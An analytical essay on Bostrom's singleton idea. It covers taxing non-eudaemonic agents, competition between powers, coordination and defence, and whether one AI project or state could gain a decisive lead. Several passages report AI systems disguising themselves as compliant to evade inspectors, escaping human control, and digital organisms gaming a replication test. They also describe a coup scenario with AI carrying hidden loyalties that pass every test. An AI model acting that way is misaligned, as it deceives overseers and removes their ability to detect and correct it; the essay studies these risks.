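Bostrom's main proposal is for a singleton to tax outsourcing to rented modules and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents might have separate tax codes. A singleton could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own, guarantee everyone's property rights, and ban the creation of the most dangerous types of agent, such as those with psychopathic tendencies.

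A general ban on outsourcing would be simpler but wasteful. If outsourcing to a module saves an upload $50 on one job and $5 on another, a ban loses both savings. A tax of $20 per job stops the outsourcing that saves $5, keeps the outsourcing that saves $50, and raises $20 to spend on eudaemonic agents.

A singleton would not have to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent. Humans benefit from many species that pose no serious threat to them, and unconscious robots could be useful in the same way, even if they owned property. Bostrom worries only about agents that would reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic ones. He wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible, or at least to keep some. Eudaemonic agents can therefore gain from others that reduce their share of the economy, provided those others make the economy grow enough to compensate.

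### The tax in numbers

A singleton could tax B's growth and give the proceeds to A. If each type has 50 units of resources, then without the tax B would gain 5 units in a year and A would gain 3. A 20 per cent tax moves one unit from B to A, so each gains 4 units, or 8 per cent.

With other shares, the tax has to be different. Let a be A's share of all resources and t the tax rate. B then grows at 0.10(1 − t), and A grows at 0.06 + 0.10t(1 − a)/a, where the last term is the subsidy. The two rates are equal when

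t = 0.4a

so the required tax is 36 per cent when A has 90 per cent of the resources, and only 4 per cent when A has 10 per cent. (The 0.4 is the gap between the growth rates, divided by B's.) This may look backwards, since A seems to need the most help when it is scarce. But when B is rare, the tax raises little money to share among many agents of type A, and has to work mainly by slowing B down. When B is common, a light tax raises a large sum for the few remaining.

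The singleton wouldn't have to keep adjusting the rate, because any fixed rate pushes the shares towards a particular balance. For a 20 per cent tax, that balance is half each. If A's share rose to 60 per cent, it would take a 24 per cent tax to keep it there, so B would gain ground. If A's share fell to 40 per cent, 16 per cent would be enough, so A would recover. Starting with 90 units for A and 10 for B, several policies would have these results after 100 years:

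| Policy | A's resources | B's resources | A's share | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30,500 | 137,800 | 18% | 0% |
| 10% tax | 47,800 | 55,300 | 46% | 25% |
| 20% tax | 49,100 | 22,000 | 69% | 50% |
| 36% tax | 44,500 | 4,900 | 90% | 90% |
| Ban on B, whose resources go to A | 33,900 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Of these policies, the 20 per cent tax leaves A richest. Under the ban, A receives everything B owned but ends up with almost a third less than under the tax, because it loses the income from taxing a more productive neighbour. A lighter tax does better over longer periods. After 200 years, A would have almost twice as much under a 10 per cent tax as under the 20 per cent tax.

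By then, though, B would hold nearly three-quarters of all resources under the lighter tax, and it would gain by abolishing the tax. A cautious singleton would probably accept slower growth to keep B smaller. The example also makes the tax look more effective by assuming that B works just as hard when taxed and that collection costs nothing.

### Why not leave it to the market?

Bostrom has three reasons for doubting that a free market alone would protect eudaemonic agents. The argument for relying on the market is that people who value such lives can spend their own money on them, and few people think governments need to tax investment so that others will enjoy themselves.

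The most obvious way for powerful agents of type B to gain at the expense of type A is theft. They might take A's property in a coup, through many small raids, or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. A could also steal from B, but the more productive side would probably gain more. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would protect only what somebody already owned, so B could still be first to claim the unowned resources of space.

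A's values might also change. Suppose the two types grow equally fast, but each year the owners of 1 per cent of A's resources adopt B's values or leave those resources to heirs with B's values. If no resources move the other way, A's share halves in 69 years.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. A million people might all want such agents to exist in the distant future but spend their money on other things, because each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem with inspecting AI systems. People who check which systems deserve support bear the burden of checking, and when everyone shares the benefits equally, selection in the model favours people who don't check.

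A singleton could solve the public-good problem by making everyone pay. It would have more trouble preventing theft by legislation, because interest groups have a strong incentive to lobby a government that can set taxes.

### What a regulator would have to observe

To collect the tax, the singleton must know each agent's type and how fast its resources are growing, including any held by hidden copies. Accountants can measure growth, but identifying the type is harder. Bostrom distinguishes the types partly by consciousness, which nobody can reliably test for. Outsourcing is easier to observe, but it is an imperfect guide because an upload that rents no modules might still do nothing except work.

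Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- how variation arises, for example through fine-tuning or self-modification
- which pressures, such as benchmarks or market performance, favour some variants over others
- which outside systems it can reach, such as web browsers and cloud computers

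They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, covering everything from prompts and memories to merged models, and to sign each variant so that it could be revoked later. A tax collector could use such records to help trace an agent's copies and descendants, but not to determine whether any of them had a life worth living.

### When agents disguise their type

If the tax depends on a visible mark, agents of type B that can fake the mark will spread. Suppose passing for A reduces B's growth by one percentage point. With equal shares and a 20 per cent tax, an honest B grows by 8 per cent. A disguised B grows by 9 per cent and at first also collects A's subsidy of two points. The disguise stops being an advantage only if it reduces B's growth by four points, which is B's whole original advantage over A. So the tax works only if pretending to be A slows B as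 much as being A would. If the disguise slows B less than that, as in this example, honest agents of type B dwindle, tax revenue falls, and A has to compete without a subsidy against a rival that grows by 9 per cent.

Farmers have had this trouble with weeds. People who weed by hand remove the plants that look least like the crop, and so favour the ones that look most like it. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives two examples, a barnyard grass that mimics rice and false flax, which resembles cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and ripening time. *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in India, where wild rice was a serious weed. Farmers received a purple-leaved variety of rice so that they could pull up anything green. Within 20 years, the purple-leaf gene had passed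 from the crop to the weeds and spread so widely among them that farmers could no longer rely on colour to tell the two apart.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, timed the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared.

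Ofria then used the same mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage actually replicated and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

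A singleton could likewise tax fast growth, whatever type an agent appeared to be. B could then avoid the tax only by hiding what it owns, which is probably harder than faking a trait. But the tax would also fall on unusually productive eudaemonic agents and on the harmless robots that Bostrom wanted to leave alone.

A singleton could also impose harsher penalties, but these can backfire. Lo and Zhao model four types of AI system. Self-directed systems put all their resources into replication. Compliant systems give up 10 per cent of their offspring to benefit humans, disguised systems give up 15 per cent to look compliant, and escaping systems give up 20 per cent to replicate beyond human control. Inspectors misjudge one in ten self-directed systems and one in ten compliant ones. Any system they judge to be self-directed loses a fixed fraction of its offspring.

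In this example, compliant systems spread fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A penalty of 10 per cent is too weak, so self-directed systems spread fastest. At 90 per cent, disguised systems do, because inspectors sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake but never punish disguised ones.

Imperfect control can work in Lo and Zhao's model, which conflicts with the claim in TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, a report on the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape. In the model, the accuracy of inspections matters more than the severity of penalties. If inspectors made mistakes 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that every penalty above about 11 per cent would favour compliance. But no penalty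 would favour compliance if disguise were less burdensome than complying.

The policy would also have to be permanent, because it changes how fast the types grow but not the types themselves. Lo and Zhao consider what happens when penalties end and humans no longer favour compliant systems in any other way. If compliance leaves a system with 5 per cent fewer successors per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls in that time to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

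Systems that respond by escaping need somewhere to go. If one country taxed type B and its neighbours did not, those systems could move to the neighbouring countries. The country with the tax would also grow more slowly than its neighbours.

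## Why would it take one agency, and could rivals do the same?

A country that is alone in taxing type B falls further behind its neighbours every year. Suppose the world consists of two blocs with 100 units of resources each. In the first, the eudaemonic type A and the reinvesting type B each hold half the resources, and the 20 per cent tax keeps them level while the whole bloc grows by 8 per cent a year. The second bloc contains only untaxed type B, so it grows by 10 per cent a year. The ratio of the first bloc's resources to the second's is therefore multiplied by 1.08/1.10 each year, and after 100 years the first bloc holds about 14 per cent of the world's resources.

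### Selection returns one level up

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on competition between local powers. A local power might control evolution among its own agents, but unless its policy also happens to maximise its output, selection starts again among the powers themselves. Those that put output first outgrow the others, and the eudaemonic powers become insignificant, disappear or give up their policies. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could produce less than its maximum without being selected against.

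The condition about output matters, since many restraints make a power stronger. A bloc that stopped its AI systems from defrauding one another would probably grow faster, and selection among blocs would then favour the restraint. Bostrom's argument applies only to restraints that reduce growth, as the tax does here:

| First bloc after 100 years | With the tax | Without the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources | 220,000 | 706,000 |
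| Share of the world | 14% | 34% |
| Type A's resources | 110,000 | 17,000 |
| Type A's share of the bloc | 50% | 2% |

Type A is more than six times richer with the tax than without it, but it is less safe, because its bloc ends up about a sixth of its neighbour's size instead of half. If the neighbour can't or won't attack, the tax is worth having even in a world with two powers.

Fear of an attack could end the policy long before any attack came. Bostrom points out that powers that expect to lose may cut back their eudaemonic activities early, so changes that would otherwise take a long time may happen at once. Suppose the first bloc's leaders think a rival twice their size could dictate terms to them. The rival would reach that size in 38 years. If the leaders keep the tax for 30 years and then drop it, they will start competing in earnest with 42 per cent less than their rival. A government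 that expects to abandon the policy eventually therefore has a reason to abandon it now, or never to adopt it. If the same growth rates applied per day instead of per year, the rival would be twice their size in 38 days.

Farming may have spread through competition of this kind. Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, describes how farmers got more food from the same area than hunter-gatherers, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. A band that preferred hunting and gathering could not secure that life by its own choice, because whether it kept its land depended on what its neighbours chose, and nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide agreement not to farm. The evidence about what people wanted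 is thin. Assadi concedes in the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that there are no memoirs by reluctant farmers, and he calls the account a plausible big picture.

Modern states seem to be under much less pressure. Many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more energy would probably help their economies. Assadi suggests that this freedom may be temporary, partly because technology has been changing too fast for selection among institutions to catch up. If progress slows, the institutions best suited to the final level of technology will have time to spread. Rapid technological change might therefore protect the habits of states from selection but do little to protect those of AI systems, which could go through many generations before the next big invention.

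### Three ways to stop the pressure

Bostrom writes that "only" a singleton could rein in evolution, but Assadi's paper names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. It defines such a future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

The most obvious such agency is a world government, whether formed by consent or conquest. It could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give their users an advantage but have bad long-run effects. Having this power doesn't guarantee that it would impose such bans or that they would last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

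The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which the competitors make and enforce rules themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that a shared pasture will be ruined unless a government manages it or enforces private ownership. If one of a hundred herders doubles his grazing, he gets all the extra grass while the total demand on the field rises by just 1 per cent, and every herder can reason the same way. The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied with cases in which the users had solved such problems without a government, sometimes for centuries.

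Assadi's example from Ostrom is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered locations, spaced so that boats wouldn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat then moved along by one location every day, so nobody could keep the best spot. They didn't need inspectors, because anyone who fished out of turn was taking a spot assigned to someone else that day, who had good reason to notice and complain.

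States have managed something similar with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators. Countries agreed to limit their use without a world government to ban them, and the campaign succeeded. Assadi says in the Hear This Idea interview that a world government could have done this more easily, through ordinary environmental regulation.

Cheating on these successful agreements differs from cheating in the two-bloc example. A fisher who takes someone else's place catches more fish that day, and a country that keeps using CFCs may get slightly cheaper refrigerators, but neither gain makes the cheater too strong for the others to stop. The bloc without the tax gains about 1.8 per cent on its rival every year, and each gain makes it better able to ignore complaints. The parties to an agreement about growth therefore have to catch violations early, while an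 agreement about fish can survive a few seasons of cheating.

Assadi's third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which means that holding resources is much easier than seizing them. If five states could not successfully attack one another, each could tax outsourcing, ban certain AI systems or give everyone a four-day week, whatever the other four did. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean were once in roughly this position. Agricultural societies could not reach them by sea, and some islanders still live as hunter-gatherers. North Korea is a more recent case. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it survives because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery within range of Seoul to devastate the city.

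Unlike the other two conditions, defence doesn't require anyone to agree to anything. This makes it the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim, since a local power with good enough defences could control evolution inside its own borders indefinitely. But it would not get a larger share of anything still unclaimed. In the two-bloc example, perfect defence would let the first bloc keep its 220,000 units while the second grew to 1.4 million. The distances between stars may eventually favour defenders, but defence might be weak for a long time before then, in which case people would have to compete hard for many generations before they could relax.

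### Multiplying the probabilities

Assadi cannot see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum for its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't supply numbers, so these are illustrative. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that no lasting world government forms. If none does, there is a 60 per cent chance that coordination also fails, and if both fail, a 50 per cent chance that defence is too weak. Multiplying these gives a minimum of 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is false, the minimum falls to about 17 per cent.

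A singleton is necessary but not sufficient for controlling evolutionary competition. A world government, for instance, might decide to leave competition alone.

The formula is easy to misuse by ignoring the word "given". Strong defences make conquest harder, so if no world government ever forms, that is some evidence that defence is strong. Someone might put the chance of weak defence at 70 per cent overall but only 50 per cent in worlds without a world government or an effective treaty. Using 70 per cent in the last step would wrongly raise the answer from 21 to 29 per cent. Ignoring "given" can also make the answer too low, because whatever keeps states from forming a world government may also keep them from making effective treaties.

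The formula is useful for showing how much confidence it takes to dismiss the problem. To get the minimum below 1 per cent with equal confidence at each step, a person would have to be about 80 per cent sure of a world government, 80 per cent sure of strong coordination if there were no such government, and 80 per cent sure of strong defence if both were missing. Near-certainty about one of the three would also be enough.

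Even so, 21 per cent would not be the probability of the disasters Bostrom describes, because Assadi's definition concerns whether anyone was able to choose the future, and an unchosen future might turn out well. Someone who shares Millidge's view that competition often produces cooperation could accept that figure and still be fairly optimistic. The premise behind the formula can also be challenged, since selection among powers could be too slow to matter, or luck could favour a power with good values at the decisive moment. Either would lower the minimum.

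### Races that everyone loses and races that someone wants

Whether coordination can work depends on why the competitors are racing. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that often share a name.

In a negative-sum race, everyone ends up worse off than they would under some available alternative. Suppose two powers each earn 100 a year and spend 40 on weapons. If both cut their spending to 10, neither becomes weaker relative to the other, and each has 30 more for other things. Each may be tempted to cheat, so they will want inspections, but both prefer a working agreement to the race. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology for making and checking commitments will end many races like this.

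The other problem arises when one competitor's values give it an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with power-maximising values. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let a colonist reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal) would not do this, because it could turn the galaxy into a great many paperclips. If its rivals started burning galaxies, it would be willing to sign a treaty against the practice. A power-maximiser would have no such reason to sign, because the treaty would forbid what it wants to do.

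How far this goes depends on what the power-maximiser values. One that wanted the most resources in the end would also lose from the waste, and might well sign. Only an agent that values the race itself, such as the speed of expansion or the building of weapons, would gain nothing from peace. Other powers could offer it extra resources to keep the peace, but that would add to the growth they hoped to limit. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to choose an opponent that wants exactly what everyone else would like to prohibit. Such agents are worth taking seriously because selection may produce them, if agents that value growth for its own sake grow a little faster than agents that merely find it useful.

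### Can good agents copy the winning strategy?

It isn't obvious that they would grow faster. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers the idea that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that its owner can later use it for almost any purpose. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

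Under this assumption, A grows slowly because it chooses to spend on enjoyment now. If A reinvested everything for a century, as B does, its 50 units would become 689,000, which is six times what it would have with the tax and 41 times what it would have without it. A could then start enjoying itself on a much larger scale.

Deciding when to stop is difficult. If B is still competing in year 101, A starts losing ground as soon as it relaxes, just as it would have in year one. Waiting helps only if strong defences, or a law that both must obey, can eventually give A a position that B cannot take from it. By then, A has gone a hundred years without the activities that made it eudaemonic, and might no longer want them.

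Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways, and lists several disadvantages that good agents could have besides facing power-maximisers:

- They may refuse to lie, steal or break promises when a rival would.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so that using it would defeat their purpose.
- They may have to protect biological humans, who are easy to harm.
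- They may spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want.
- Their values may be harder to spread by persuasion.
- They may stop to think about the consequences, and lose time to a rival that doesn't.

A commenter on the talk also raised the possibility of a race to launch space probes, which would favour whoever was least interested in reflecting before launching. The same commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, having most of the resources would offer little protection.

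Wei Dai, another writer on AI, replied to Paul Christiano with the more basic objection that people can copy a strategy only if they understand it, and a superhuman AI may use strategies they don't. Wei Dai added that an assistant that deferred to its owner's mistakes would do worse than a rival that made none. Christiano's simplest way of handling people who care less about the distant future was to give them less weight in it from the start. Wei Dai objected that even this one-time loss could mean giving up much of what the universe has to offer, if on reflection people would have wanted to care more.

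Caring about what happens after a defeat can also be a weakness. Suppose a good power values its own victory at 10, a rival's victory at 6 and the destruction of both at zero. The rival values its own victory at 10 and everything else at zero. In a war, each side has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 40 per cent chance that both are destroyed. For the good power, war is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8, less than the 6 it gets by giving in. For the rival, war is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and giving in is worth zero. The rival's threat of war is therefore credible, but the good power's is not, because everyone can see that it would rather surrender.

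Agreements can fix some of these disadvantages. If most firms would prefer not to lie to their customers but feel they must in order to keep up with competitors, they have good reason to support a law against it. A careless agent might slow down if shown what it was risking by its own standards. The remaining disadvantages are those where a fully informed rival is happy with things as they are. Good agents then have to restrain the rival or prevent it from arising, and they may still need to coordinate with one another. Wei Dai drew a similar conclusion about the assumption as a whole, arguing that it is best seen as a goal to work towards. If it proves too hard to make true, his alternatives include seeking a large enough lead to stop dangerous AI systems from arising, or getting the world's governments to stop them together.

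### Would a narrow treaty be enough?

A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested tolerating all values except power-maximising ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but said someone would still have to go through the other possible disadvantages. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least when it involves power-maximisers, despite the risks of such control.

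Under the narrow ban, states could keep their own taxes, laws and borders, and most agents could live as they liked. The ban would not have to work perfectly from the first day. If a hidden power-maximiser had a millionth of everyone else's combined resources and grew by 10 per cent a year while they grew by 8, it would need about 750 years to catch up, so inspectors who missed it once would have many more chances to find it. If those growth rates were daily instead of yearly, inspectors would have about two years.

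The ban would still have to apply worldwide, because such agents could grow in a single safe haven. It would also need a workable definition of these agents. Another listener noted that the first ones would be only partly power-maximising, and Carlsmith answered that the pressure would apply to every degree of power-maximising, so constraints would have to as well. A company that pursues growth with no clear idea of what the growth is for may already be partly power-maximising. Inspectors would have to set a threshold, and the more cautiously they set it, the more ordinary competition they would regulate.

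Enforcement might not require a central authority. Suppose five equal powers sign the treaty, and one leaves and grows by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 8. The defector would take 76 years to become larger than the other four combined, and until then they could overpower it if only size mattered. But each of the four would rather let the other three fight. At Alanya, the fisher who lost his place for the day had a personal reason to act, and a treaty on AI would need to give somebody a similarly direct reason to stop violations.

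Whether this arrangement would count as a singleton depends on which of Bostrom's descriptions one uses. It would not have both of the powers in the 2005 note, because its members would keep control of taxation and territory. It would probably also fail the test in the EA Forum entry, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, since states that cooperate on one subject may disagree on others. But Bostrom also writes in the note that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. If anything with that ability is a singleton, a strong enough treaty is one, and the claim that only a singleton can solve the global problem of evolution is partly true by definition.

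Strictly, the note doesn't commit Bostrom to this, since all singletons could have the ability even if other things have it too. But the concept was loosely defined from the beginning. In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition and wrote that the idea had more to do with "global efficiency" than with unity of mind, and that a wasteful race to colonise space was incompatible with it. On that reading, a world that avoids such races is already much of the way to being a singleton, however it avoids them.

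Bostrom's 2004 paper considers a possible counterexample, a general war over resources. He doubts that eudaemonic agents would all fight on one side, so some might bargain their way into the winning coalition. If its members could bind themselves permanently, the surviving eudaemonic agents would be safe forever, even though nobody had set out to build a world order to protect them. Bostrom counts this coalition as a kind of singleton, and recommends creating a singleton directly to avoid the war.

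Political history has similar borderline cases. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely joined the former colonies. A worldwide confederation of that sort could be called either a weak world government or a strong treaty.

Bostrom argues that where defence is weak and restraint slows growth, something has to bind every major power for as long as the danger lasts, and that a group of well-meaning powers is not enough if it leaves out one serious rival. This would be false if selection among powers were too weak to matter. The argument also doesn't favour a world government over other ways of binding the powers. Anyone who accepts it because "singleton" can mean a treaty should not later take it as a reason to put one government or one AI in charge. Under a treaty among five powers, each keeps its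 own army, so the other four can resist if one turns tyrannical.

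## Could one AI project or state pull far enough ahead to become a singleton?

A singleton can also form without anyone's agreement, if one competitor gets so far ahead that the others can't stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from this definition. A country that had a decisive strategic advantage but left its neighbours to set their own taxes and borders would not be a singleton, though it could probably become one when it chose.

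AI could produce such a lead in four steps:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, so each generation helps to build a better one sooner.
2. The first project to reach this point speeds up while its rivals still work at the old pace, and its lead widens.
3. The leader holds its rivals back. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects.
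4. The leader uses its better AI to gain weapons, wealth or political control, until nobody can resist it.

Bostrom didn't recommend creating a singleton this way, since he wanted a singleton partly to prevent anyone from using a decisive lead against everyone else. A state with such a lead might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom points out that a singleton created before anyone had that lead could have shared the benefits more equally.

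### What a few months are worth

Suppose two AI projects are three months apart, and measure each by how much research its AI systems can do in a day. If that amount doubles every year, the leader can do 19 per cent more than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader can do eight times as much, and if it doubles every week, about 8,200 times as much. The general formula is

leader's output ÷ rival's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

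The lead is three months in every case, but it matters far more when progress is fast.

Now suppose that both projects double their output every year until their AI can run the research by itself, and every month after that. The leader reaches that point three months before its rival and grows eightfold in that time. From then on both double monthly, so the leader's output stays eight times its rival's. If the technology allows only ten monthly doublings, the leader stops growing in month ten and the rival catches up in month thirteen.

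In this example the leader has its full advantage for only seven months. To become a singleton, it would have to use that time to do something lasting, such as disabling its rival or taking resources the rival couldn't take back.

### Who would hold the lead?

An AI system that no longer obeyed its developers might hold the lead. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. These copies would work around the clock and think much faster than people. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover would produce a singleton only if the AIs behind it then acted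 as one agency.

A company's executives or a few officials might hold the lead, rather than a whole project or state. Even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone, or build systems that pass every test but have hidden loyalties. They could also keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

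One scenario in the paper combines all three. In 2030 the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, and outsiders can't detect it because their own AI is weaker. The armed forces deploy drones and tanks that carry the same loyalty, and he eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House. A plotter wouldn't have to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

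A coup of this kind captures one country, so it would lead to a singleton only if that country could dominate the others. Forethought thinks this is possible for whichever country leads in AI. The plotters might also lose power later, because AI systems with hidden goals could help with the coup and then seize control for themselves.

A state could also hold the lead without any coup, by controlling its AI companies or running a central project. (Governments and voters might instead hand authority to an AI willingly, which wouldn't require a lead at all.)

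### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state with a lead in AI might become a singleton without fighting anyone. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could end this pattern. Countries could then spend their output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would keep getting faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

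Its simplest model gives an economy's output after t years as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is 50 per cent larger grows 50 per cent faster. Suppose that two blocs don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology. One starts with 60 units of output and grows by 6 per cent a year at first, while the other starts with 40 and grows by 4 per cent:

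| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output two months after the last row. Real growth would have to slow before then, but the argument requires only that it doesn't slow too early.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull far enough ahead. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75 per cent traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of winning. The United States and its allies together already produce that much.

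Forethought thinks that the United States might also get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (Eight times 25 per cent is impossible, of course. But if American output went from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 per cent.)

Assadi draws the same comparison with other figures. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15. He suggests a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly where he puts China and the United States, to perhaps 95. The 95 looks too high. Britain's output rose from 1/99 of the rest of the world's to 15/85, a factor of about 17, and the same factor would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. This would still be enough for Forethought's argument.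 But Britain did not take over the world with its 15 per cent, and Assadi adds that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, leaving the balance of power much as it was.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. In Forethought's illustration, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third, but a country that had more than half of the total still has more than half. That country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output doubled every few weeks, it might consider a short slowdown worth accepting for permanent dominance.

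If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members of a winning bloc who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

The leading country's growth must end at some point, and then other countries could catch up. The leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that temporarily produced 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources and so make its lead permanent. It is less clear that a country producing 60 per cent could claim more than 60 per cent of those resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

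One company would find all this much harder. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and then keeps its monopoly for nine more months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, in which case the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and need nearly nine years to pass $400 trillion. Forethought originally judged this route plausible but unlikely, and later thought it somewhat more plausible because AI might be well beyond AGI by then.

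### How close the competitors are in late 2026

By public measures, nobody has a lead of this kind. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 (Simon Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

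In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the current score of the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models were 71 to 130 days behind at release, so these figures show no obvious widening of the gap since 2024.

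Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The private benchmarks probably measure the models' abilities more accurately.

These gaps are small at the current pace, but the pace is changing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace,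 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

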